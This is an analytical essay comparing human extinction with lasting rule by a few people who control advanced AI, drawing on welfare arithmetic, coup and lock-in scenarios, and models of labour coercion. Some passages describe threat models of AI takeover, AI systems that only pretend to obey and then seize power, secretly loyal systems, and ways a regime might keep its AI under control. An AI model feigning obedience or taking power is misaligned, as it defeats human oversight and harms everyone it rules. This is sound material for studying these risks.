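# Expected welfare when a few people control AI and what it produces, compared with human extinction

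## The outcomes being compared and how their value is measured

Researchers who study the long-run effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two disasters. In one, every human dies. In the other, billions of people live under a small group of rulers whom they cannot remove, because the rulers alone direct the AI systems that produce goods and enforce orders. Writers on the subject often group these outcomes together. But a government may have to accept a higher risk of one to lower the risk of the other, and then it matters which is worse and by how much.

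### Who holds power, and who survives

Concentrated control of AI means that one person or a small group directs nearly all advanced AI and decides how its output is used, with no effective check by others. The most direct route is human takeover, in which people use obedient AI to seize control of a country or the world. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a less direct route, in which a developer makes its systems widely available, captures almost all the economic benefit and so comes to dominate the economy. They call a concentration of power extreme only if AI lets a few actors acquire the power, those actors use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

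Concentrated control by itself meets only the first of those conditions, while a coercive hierarchy meets all of them. A coercive hierarchy is a lasting social order in which many people obey a few because of force or dependence, and can neither leave the order nor change it. A small group could in principle hold all the power and use it generously, or give it back, so a separate argument is needed to show that concentrated control would lead to a coercive hierarchy.

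In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against the wishes of humans, who may or may not survive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined an argument about such an event, the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans. In a human takeover, somebody intends the disempowerment. Which kind of takeover occurs may affect how well the future goes. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks it plausible that future AI systems would live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, though he offers this as a rough research note.

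The outcomes also differ in what people would lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer secure food and shelter or build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation). Bales was writing about AI takeover, but these terms are also useful for describing human takeover. Under a human dictator, humanity as a species escapes disenfranchisement in this sense, because a human still steers events, but the dictator's subjects may suffer domination and incapacitation.

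Extinction means that all humans die and leave no descendants. The definition includes descendants because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, nobody need mourn if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species with the same capacity for thought and feeling.

The categories overlap in some cases. An AI takeover may spare humans. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity but conserves the species, as people have conserved giant pandas. Human rulers may let others die, because rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers lose a selfish reason to keep anyone else alive. A takeover that left only a few thousand insiders and their children alive would not count as extinction, even though nearly everybody had died. The death toll is therefore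 a poor guide to how bad an outcome is, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out when it distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover that spares humans could also make later extinction more likely. Bales notes that people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's decisions, and that rule by AI systems without this concern would remove that safeguard.

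### What could be scarce

Control over AI gives power over people mainly if it gives control over things they need. In an economy where AI systems do most of the work, human labour would no longer be scarce, so workers could no longer use it to bargain. Computing power (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) would still be limited, as would energy and land for data centres, farms and homes. Whoever owns the chips might have cheap and plentiful AI labour that nobody else could get.

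This makes "scarcity" ambiguous. Land is scarce because nobody can make much more of it, but food or medicine might be scarce for the ruled only because the rulers withhold what the machines produce. Faster growth would not fix that kind of shortage.

AI computing power is already concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies compete with one another and answer to governments, so this does not amount to concentrated control, but a group seeking such control would have only a few companies to capture.

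### Welfare, the zero point and expected value

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Comparing a hierarchy with extinction requires a zero point on the welfare scale, the level at which a life is neither better nor worse for its subject than no life. Suppose a woman rates her life at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the zero point is 2, her welfare is +2 and her life is worth living. If it is 5, her welfare is −1 and her life is worse for her than no life. Anyone who claims that a population's lives are worse than nothing therefore has to defend their choice of zero point as well as their measurement of welfare.

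Total welfare is the sum over all lives counted, and average welfare is that total divided by the number of lives. Suppose a society has one ruler with a welfare of +50 and 99 subjects with +1 each. Its total welfare is 149 and its average is 1.49. If each subject's welfare falls to −1, the total drops to −49 and the average to −0.49. The total and average always have the same sign, so they agree on whether the society is better than nothing. They differ in how they depend on size, since ten such societies have ten times the total but the same average.

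Total and average welfare can both be positive even when most people have lives worse than no life. If the 99 subjects are each at −0.4 and the ruler is at +50, the total is +10.4 and the average is about +0.1. A ruling class enriched by AI could produce this pattern if its welfare were very high, so the median is also useful to a reader who cares about the typical subject.

Modellers usually give extinction the value zero, because a sum over no lives is zero. (An average over no lives is undefined.) *Beyond Existential Risk* applies this convention to each person, assigning a wellbeing of 0 to anyone who does not exist in an outcome. Greaves uses a similar convention, taking the value of humanity's future to be the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The extinction is assumed to be painless because billions of violent deaths would involve suffering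 that the zero leaves out. An extinction that left behind digital minds (computer systems that might have welfare of their own) could also have a value well above or below zero. Philosophers also dispute whether early extinction would be bad at all, a question largely within population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

Because nobody knows which future will occur, the options are compared by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the future without that loss is worth 100, refusing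 the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has a value of 95. The two options would be equally good if the loss were 1%.

The paper splits such a difference into two parts with the formula

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b),

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, x marks the action under study and b the baseline of doing nothing useful. For the world government the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1, the gain from a safer future, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, the loss from a worse one. The sum is −4. Catastrophe has the value zero throughout this arithmetic, whatever form it takes. That is harmless when the alternative is a merely somewhat worse civilisation. It is no use for deciding between extinction and a permanent tyranny, because both of those are catastrophes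 and the formula sets them equal.

### Three grades of dystopia

Someone who calls a future dystopian may mean that it is worth less than the good future humanity could have had, that it is worth almost nothing, or that it is worth less than nothing, so that extinction would have been better. People often confuse these claims, partly because the standard definitions allow it.

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, under which a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little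 or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the last as "a world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime has enslaved people into very constrained lives. That description suggests lives not worth living, while "little or no value" suggests a future whose value is close to zero. Losing potential requires neither, since a comfortable but permanently stunted civilisation would also have lost most of what it could have become. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says only that a dystopian civilisation lacks most value. It also gives Ord's division of dystopias by who wants them: nobody, some of the people living in them, or most of them. A coercive hierarchy is clearly of the second kind, since some people want it and force it on the rest.

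Greaves offers a definition precise enough to put numbers in. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after X]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the future beforehand, X is immediate painless extinction and α is a large fraction. In words, the event must destroy a large share of what extinction would destroy. She thinks 90% a sensible value for α and 50% also reasonable. The table uses invented values, with extinction at 0 and the expected future at 100.

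| Outcome | Value | Share of expected value lost | Catastrophe if α = 50% | Catastrophe if α = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunted but tolerable hierarchy | 40 | 60% | Yes | No |
| Hierarchy worth almost nothing | 2 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchy worth less than nothing | −30 | 130% | Yes | Yes |

With the lower threshold, all the hierarchies count as existential catastrophes, so the label doesn't show which of them would be worse than extinction. Two people can agree that permanent AI-backed tyranny would be an existential catastrophe while one values it at 40 and the other at −30. Bostrom considered the concept most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Extinction and a coercive hierarchy are often both in the very bad group, where the concept is least useful.

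### What the comparison depends on

How long the hierarchy lasts may matter more than anything else, because extinction is final and even a very secure regime might fall. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance that someone eventually overthrows it. Suppose, using figures that are not hers, that extinction is worth 0, the dictatorship is worth −1 if it lasts forever, and the future after a successful revolt is worth +100. The expected value is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 100 = +0.01, slightly better than extinction. In general, a 1% chance of escape outweighs the bad case only if the recovered future is more than 99 times as good as the permanent dictatorship is bad. If the chance of falling is instead 1% *per year*, the regime has a 63% chance of falling within its first century. The people it rules might not know whether it can fall. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has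 made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner core knows this, and everyone else still reasonably has hope.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the world of a permanent dictator could fall anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. The paper rejects the argument that a ruler with the resources of whole planets would spend most of them on doing good, even if the ruler's wish to do good were faint. According to that argument, each extra unit of wealth adds less to a person's own comfort, while the satisfaction of promoting the good grows roughly in line with spending on it, so the ruler would soon run out of comforts to buy and spend the rest on doing good. The paper objects that some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, have no natural limit, and that a ruler's moral aims may be mistaken, so that the resources go to endless temples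 to a favoured god, for example.

That reply is persuasive about the best use of the cosmos, but much less so about whether the ruled would have lives worth living, since they might need only a tiny share of a very rich economy. A dictator who spent 99.9% of everything on temples and 0.1% on the population could waste nearly all of humanity's potential while billions of people still lived good lives. But the dictator could instead spend that 0.1% on surveillance and punishment. How the ruled fare therefore depends on whether rulers want anything from them, such as obedience or visible inferiority, that makes their lives worse.

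Finally, total welfare depends on population size as well as on the average, whether that average is positive or negative. Ten billion people at −1 a year for a century make a total of −1,000 billion, while a million people in the same conditions make −100 million. Greaves describes an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates so many tormented people within one century that the harm rivals extinction, though everything returns to normal afterwards. Rulers with advanced AI could also decide how many people, or digital minds, to support. If those lives fall below the zero point, a ruler who supports fewer of them does less harm.

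## From control of AI to lasting rule: the scenario arguments

No small group has ever held lasting control of advanced AI, so writers who think it could happen rely on scenario arguments, based on what the technology might do and what people might want. Their argument has four premises: AI systems replace the people whose cooperation rulers have needed, a few people hold the best of these systems, those people gain political control, and nothing later removes them. Even if all four are true, a further argument is needed to show that everyone else would survive under their rule.

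### Rulers who no longer need people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that a dictator cannot run a country alone. Dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to produce things, and each of these people has a little power because they can refuse. AI that could do all this work and obeyed one person would take that power away from everyone else.

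In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how governments have been shaped by their need for people's cooperation. A state that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them. A state that recruits its soldiers and police from the population can't treat that population too badly, because the soldiers may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. These states have been freer to ignore their citizens, and have used the money to keep elites and armies loyal. The comparison supports the premise only in part, since an oil state still needs human guards, who can change sides.

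Earlier machines each took over a narrow task, and the workers they replaced moved to other work that still needed people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that AI could automate many kinds of labour at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Someone who could use AI to run projects of that size would not have to persuade all those people that the project was acceptable.

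This premise holds only if AI does so much of the work that the people who still have jobs couldn't bring the ruler down by quitting. A ruler who has automated the army but needs human engineers to keep the power stations running still depends on the engineers. A survey cited by 80,000 Hours suggests that automation this broad might be much harder than automating individual tasks. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform every human task by 2047, but their estimate for the automation of every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. Physical work is particularly hard to automate. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it adds that robots able to match humans at every task would require significant technical progress.

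Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether AI can meet this standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) notes that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities not yet demonstrated. It also warns against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction, and the same caution applies to a path to tyranny. An AI system outperforming experts on a test is weak evidence that an army or a tax office could run without any human who might refuse an order. The first premise is therefore still a forecast, though rapid progress in AI makes it easier to take seriously.

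### A few people with the best systems

If everybody had equally good AI, replacing workers would not by itself put anyone in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives several reasons to expect unequal access. Only a few organisations develop the most capable systems, and rising costs or a government decision to merge their projects could leave even fewer. Once AI systems can do AI research better than people, the leading developer can use its systems to build better ones, so its lead may grow. *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

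Even a short lead in AI could matter if AI greatly speeds up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They argue that once the two are comparable, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. At that speed, a developer one year ahead of its rivals would be ahead by ten years of progress at the old rate.

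A few people can take over an organisation's lead in AI only if everyone else in the organisation loses their say in how it is used. Executives could cause this by replacing employees with AI, or by citing security to keep the best systems for themselves. An official supervising a national project could do the same.

Power may still stay distributed. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI might improve itself only slowly, or that a burst of improvement might soon end, which would let competitors catch up. Developers might also rely less on expensive training and more on giving a finished system extra computing time, so that more companies could afford to compete. Voters, civil servants and journalists also have power today and will try to keep it. 80,000 Hours replies that most of them can resist only if they can tell what is happening, and that institutions may have very little time to adapt.

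I think this objection is the best reason to doubt the second premise, because the premise depends on how much progress in AI research speeds up further progress, which nobody knows.

### Routes to political control

People with much better AI than everyone else would still have to turn it into power over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways to do this. A head of state or a general could have AI systems that obey them personally. A developer could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve the developer. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI that outperforms any human at strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

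AI systems could end up obeying one person even if nobody planned it. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat rushes robot soldiers into service. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when they conflict. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but in other countries a few battalions have been enough to seize power when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene. A plotter would have fewer people to win over if machines replaced the soldiers.

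Control could also come through wealth. 80,000 Hours describes a company or country that keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows until it has more than 99% of the world's resources. A company that starts with 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3% would produce 99% of the total after about 40 years, or after about 14 if its output doubled every year. This assumes that nobody copies the technology, taxes the profits or takes over the company, which is a strong assumption over 40 years. Long before then, though, the company might pay most of its government's taxes, which would give the government less reason to serve anyone else.

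Most people would lose from such changes, so they would have good reason to act together to stop them. 80,000 Hours therefore lists interference with public understanding as another danger. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. Those with the best AI could use it to tailor persuasion to individual legislators. Events may also move too fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. 80,000 Hours calls interference with public understanding the least studied of the dangers it discusses. It doubts that such interference would be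 enough without wealth or force, and allows that people may already be hard to manipulate.

The profile's hypothetical scenario combines several of these dangers without a coup. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, merges the country's AI projects under a nine-member council. Apex takes three seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035 the executives of Apex and another company could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and choose what the other members read.

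A group that controlled one government would still not control most of the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore also assumes that rapid progress might give the leading country dominance over all the others, so that whoever seized that country could go on to control the rest. This assumption matters because rival states have brought down some dictatorships in the past.

### What has ended regimes, and how AI might prevent it

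The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. He reasoned that if it was by nature, they would hardly count as a global catastrophic risk, but if future rulers could learn to avoid earlier rulers' mistakes, totalitarianism would be among the most important of these risks. In extracts on the blog Econlib (2005), he pointed out that war ended Hitler's regime, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime has to find successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it also has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they see abroad may destroy their faith. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. On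 Econlib (2008), he later gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and admitted that this involved guesswork.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines how advanced AI would affect each cause of collapse. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lock-in means that a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes very unlikely ever to change.

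AI could solve the problem of succession after a ruler dies. A founder can leave written instructions, but these may not show what the founder would have thought about a new problem. An AI system with detailed knowledge of the founder's wishes could answer such questions for as long as somebody kept it running. Engineers could keep the instructions from decaying by storing copies in many places and using error-correcting codes, which detect and repair small faults in data. Longer human lives might prolong a ruler's time in power surprisingly little. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

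Regimes can fall because guards and soldiers defect, but AI forces that shared the regime's aims would have no reason to. Ordinary people can also revolt or stop work, but strikes would achieve little in an economy that didn't need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and suppress it before it became a threat. A regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals to bring it down.

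The AI systems would still have to learn about the world to do their jobs, and learning might change their aims. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the regime could regularly restore them to earlier, tested versions, put important decisions to many copies and follow the majority, and have some systems supervise others. A regime that feared change enough could also forbid philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress.

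Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are confident that it could preserve its instructions and defend itself, but less confident that its AI would keep faithfully following those instructions. They explicitly argue about what is feasible and say little about what is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution they could not later change.

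The argument also assumes that the regime starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. A group that has just taken over one country is far from that position. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate its rivals, internal resistance and social change, and that no totalitarian state has come close. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own case that this may be the most important century in history.

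*AGI and Lock-in* answers the problem of the starting position by arguing that the regime needn't be stable at first. It could secure itself for a few decades, use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and continue from there.

### How the chance of collapse determines a regime's lifespan

Small differences in the yearly chance of collapse greatly change how long a regime lasts. If the chance is *p* every year, the regime lasts 1/*p* years on average, and the probability that it survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. A yearly chance of 2% gives an average life of 1/0.02 = 50 years, while 0.001% gives 1/0.00001 = 100,000 years.

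| Yearly chance of collapse | Mean life | Probability of lasting 100 years | Probability of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

The chance of collapse comes from several causes, so removing one of them may not help a regime much. Suppose the 2% yearly chance is made up of 0.5% each from succession, revolt, defection by guards and foreign rivals. A regime that solved only succession would still face a yearly chance of 1.5% and last 67 years on average. If it solved everything except foreign rivals, it would last 200 years on average. For a regime to last 100,000 years, AI would have to help bring all of these dangers, and any that nobody had thought of, almost to zero, and a single remaining weakness could keep its lifespan within the range of ordinary history.

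A regime's annual chance of collapse could fall over time if it keeps investing in its own security. If the chance started at 2% and halved every ten years, the regime would have roughly a three in four chance of never collapsing. Any collapse would most likely come early, so the first few decades would be the best time for opponents to act.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters when comparing a hierarchy with extinction. Someone might be 99% sure that an AI-backed dictatorship would be as fragile as the 2% regime, and give a 1% chance to its being as stable as the 0.001% one. The expected length of its rule would still be 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about 1,050 years, and the stable case would account for 1,000 of them. If life under the regime were worse than no life, most of the expected suffering would come from that 1% chance. All these rates are invented, and no one has measured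 the rate for a regime that runs on AI.

### Why the ruled might survive

Lasting control by people makes human extinction less likely, because the rulers themselves want to live. But it would not necessarily save the billions of people outside the ruling group.

If the AI is obedient, other people die only if the rulers order it or neglect them while controlling everything they need. Some rulers may want subjects. A ruler who enjoys admiration, worship or rank needs other people to provide it and may not accept machines as a substitute, and a ruler with a religious or political mission needs people to convert.

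Keeping people alive might also be cheap. At $3 a day each, supporting eight billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year. An economy that produced $10,000 trillion a year, very roughly a hundred times what the world produces now, could pay for this with less than 0.1% of its output. A ruler who cared only slightly whether other people survived might spend that much. But the estimate assumes present prices, and the price of food could rise steeply if machines competed with people for land and energy.

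80,000 Hours considers a more hopeful possibility, in which the rulers choose to let most people live better than the richest do today. Governments often repress people to protect their own power, and rulers who could never lose power would not have that reason to torture dissidents or ban free speech. The person who ended up ruling might even have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from building dangerous AI.

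The profile describes these arguments as not very convincing, and there are reasonable grounds for doubt. Rulers who are secure in power have one less motive for cruelty, but they also have no need to keep anybody content, so their subjects' welfare would depend on the rulers' character and any spite or fanaticism they brought with them. People willing to seize power may also be worse than average in other ways.

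Still, the hopeful cases show that concentration of control alone does not prove that a catastrophe would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that people who hand decisions to AI are not permanently disempowered if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and still have institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose these safeguards.

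### How lost influence could end in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which nobody needs to seize power. Companies hand AI first their work and then their decisions, to avoid being overtaken by competitors that do. About 60% of US output now goes to pay workers, and about 70% is consumer spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for one another. If wages disappeared and nobody redistributed the profits, most people would have little to spend, and production would shift towards whatever AI-run businesses wanted to buy. Governments funded by taxes on those businesses would have less reason to intervene. Richer companies would also have more influence over politics and culture, which would make the process harder to stop.

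In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the extreme version, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and nobody maintains the supply chains that keep humans alive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources.

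The last step is the least secure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, even though people live in many places and in very different conditions. People also need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish. Rising prices would starve people who owned nothing long before threatening the owners of land and machines. Unless those owners eventually lost their property or control of it, they would survive as a small class, and the outcome would be closer to a hierarchy after mass death than to extinction.

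Whether the process ends in hierarchy or extinction may depend on how much competition remains. A ruler without rivals could refuse to turn the last farmland over to data centres, while the leaders of a company or country in a close race might believe they could not refuse. By the same reasoning, a monopoly on AI would ease the pressure to neglect safety, and 80,000 Hours considers this a real argument in favour of concentration. But it also warns that the struggle to become the monopolist could lead people to take greater risks. Concentrating control could therefore raise the risk of extinction during that struggle, even if it lowered the risk afterwards.

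The rulers might also lose control of their own AI. A group could use systems that only pretend to obey, and *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such a coup might succeed briefly before the systems took power for themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant regime would find it easier to make AI reliable, because it could make do with human-level AI, test it for as long as it liked and ban anything more capable. This applies only once the regime is dominant, because a group still fighting for power would not have as much time.

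The possibility that rulers would fail to control AI is not reassuring on the whole. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a failure would probably leave misaligned systems in charge, so AI takeover would replace human takeover. Doubt about controlling AI helps mainly if would-be rulers share it and decide that trying to take over is too dangerous.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario argument can show that an outcome is possible by describing steps that could lead to it without breaking any known law of nature or requiring anyone to act very strangely. It can also show which conditions the outcome depends on. If lasting rule requires AI to replace human soldiers and officials, then keeping people in those jobs would prevent it, whatever happened to the economy. If lasting rule requires the absence of foreign rivals, then a coup in one of several countries with similar AI is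 less dangerous than a coup in a country that dominates the rest.

Scenarios are much worse at showing how likely such events are. If each of the four premises has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. Neither estimate is obviously unreasonable, and we couldn't learn which is closer to the truth from any detail in a story about Apex AI. A more detailed story may even mislead, because every added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Multiplying the probabilities for one story also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so a low figure for one route can't rule the outcome out.

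No lasting world regime has ever existed, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about the future. Estimates of frequency have to start from regimes that did exist, and all of those still needed people to guard them.

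## Economic models of coercion, scarcity and redistribution

Scenarios in which a small group might gain lasting control leave open why that group would then coerce everyone else. Coercion costs money, because rulers have to pay for guards, prisons and surveillance, so economists ask what rulers get in return. The material gains are forced labour, seized property and protection against revolt. Some rulers may also enjoy cruelty or rank for its own sake, which is a question for psychologists. Advanced AI could remove the motive to force people to work but leave the others in place.

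### Why employers use force

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) tried to explain why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. In his account, the Muscovite state was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russia had conquered so much territory that land was plentiful and peasants were scarce. A peasant who disliked his terms could move to another estate or to the newly opened country along the Volga, so landowners had to bid against one another for workers.

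Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on free land. A landowner would have to pay the family at least 10 sacks to work for him, which would leave him nothing. If the government forbids the family to leave his land, and the family needs only 4 sacks to live, he can take the other 6. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three.

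By the same reasoning, force stops being profitable when labour is cheap. If the population grows until an extra family adds only 4 sacks to the harvest, free people will work for 4 sacks because they have no better choice. The landowner then gains nothing by owning them, and Domar called doing so "pointless". Land is now scarce, and the landowner can live on the rent.

Domar thought slavery could persist even where free people work better. Suppose a free worker produces 14 sacks of grain for a wage of 9, while a slave produces 10 and eats 4. The owner would have 5 sacks left after paying the free worker but 6 after feeding the slave, so he keeps the slave. New technology can make slavery more or less profitable relative to free labour. The cotton gin, for example, greatly increased the profits of American slavery.

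Domar admitted that his model left out politics. Landowners need a government willing to tie peasants to the land, and the model does not determine whether they will have one. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return, and Domar had to use political explanations, such as disagreement among the landowners. Klein and Ogilvie later tested his economic argument on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom there, although politics mattered too.

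A later model, in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), helps to explain why scarce labour has sometimes freed people and sometimes enslaved them. An employer first decides how much force to buy, which can mean armed guards, confiscated identity papers or a friendly court. The employer also offers a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker then either accepts or runs away. If she runs, she gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of her life elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, which is also the probability that the work succeeds.

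The employer sees only the result, so he has to reward success to get any effort. Force makes running away less attractive, which lets him offer a smaller reward. Each extra unit of force cuts the reward by one unit, but he pays rewards only when the work succeeds, so on average the extra unit saves him *a*. He therefore buys force until the cost of one more unit equals that saving:

ηχ′(g) = a.

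Here χ(*g*) is a cost that rises more and more steeply with *g*, and η reflects how expensive the law and technology make force. If χ(*g*) = *g*²/2, the employer chooses *g* = *a*/η, so an employer whose workers succeed 80% of the time uses twice as much force as one whose workers succeed 40% of the time.

Coercion and effort therefore rise together. Workers work harder when force is cheaper, and employers use more force when hard work is more valuable. The worker gets *ū* − *g* whether she stays or runs, so coercion always makes her worse off, most of all under the most productive employers. It also lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, because it is a costly way of moving wealth from one to the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coerced workers have often earned nearly as much as comparable free workers, so income can be a poor guide to welfare under a coercive hierarchy.

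In this model, scarce labour encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable. But it also discourages coercion by raising wages elsewhere, which gives workers somewhere better to go if they escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was larger in Western Europe after the Black Death. In Eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and Western buyers wanted grain, population decline came with more serfdom. They offer this as a plausible interpretation and do not test it.

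The value of running away also depends on how many other employers use coercion. In the model, it equals the wage in free employment minus γ/(1 − γ) times the average level of coercion, where γ is the chance that a runaway meets another coercive employer. The multiplier is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.9. If one regime governed the whole world, workers would have no free employer to run to.

### When human labour is worth nothing

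Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the worker produces something valuable, so they do not discuss what happens when she can't. In their model, the employer's payoff is the value of the output minus wages and the cost of force. If the output is worth nothing, force brings no return, and a profit-seeking employer will not pay for it. Rulers of a fully automated economy would therefore have no financial reason to run plantations or labour camps.

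This is a serious point in favour of the optimists, because the wish for cheap labour motivated much of the worst oppression in history. But the same change removes the financial reason to keep people alive. The landowner who took 6 of the family's 10 sacks left them the other 4 because they could not farm if they starved. If machines reduce the value of the family's work to 3 sacks, he loses a sack a year by giving them the 4 they need to live.

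Free people in Domar's crowded society could at least earn enough to live on, but competition from AI could push wages below that level. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Matthew Barnett's argument that people need a certain wage to survive because they have to eat, while AI systems do not. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, if wages fell that far, the worker would receive the full value of *ū*, with nothing subtracted for force, but *ū* might be too little to live on.

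Coercion might be greater in the years before full automation than now or afterwards. In the model, employers coerce workers more when force is inexpensive, when workers have no better alternatives and when their work is valuable. AI could make force less expensive through automated surveillance and eliminate most other jobs while some people's work was still needed. As the cost of force approaches zero, the employer in the model pushes effort towards its upper limit, even when the last bit of effort harms the worker more than its output is worth.

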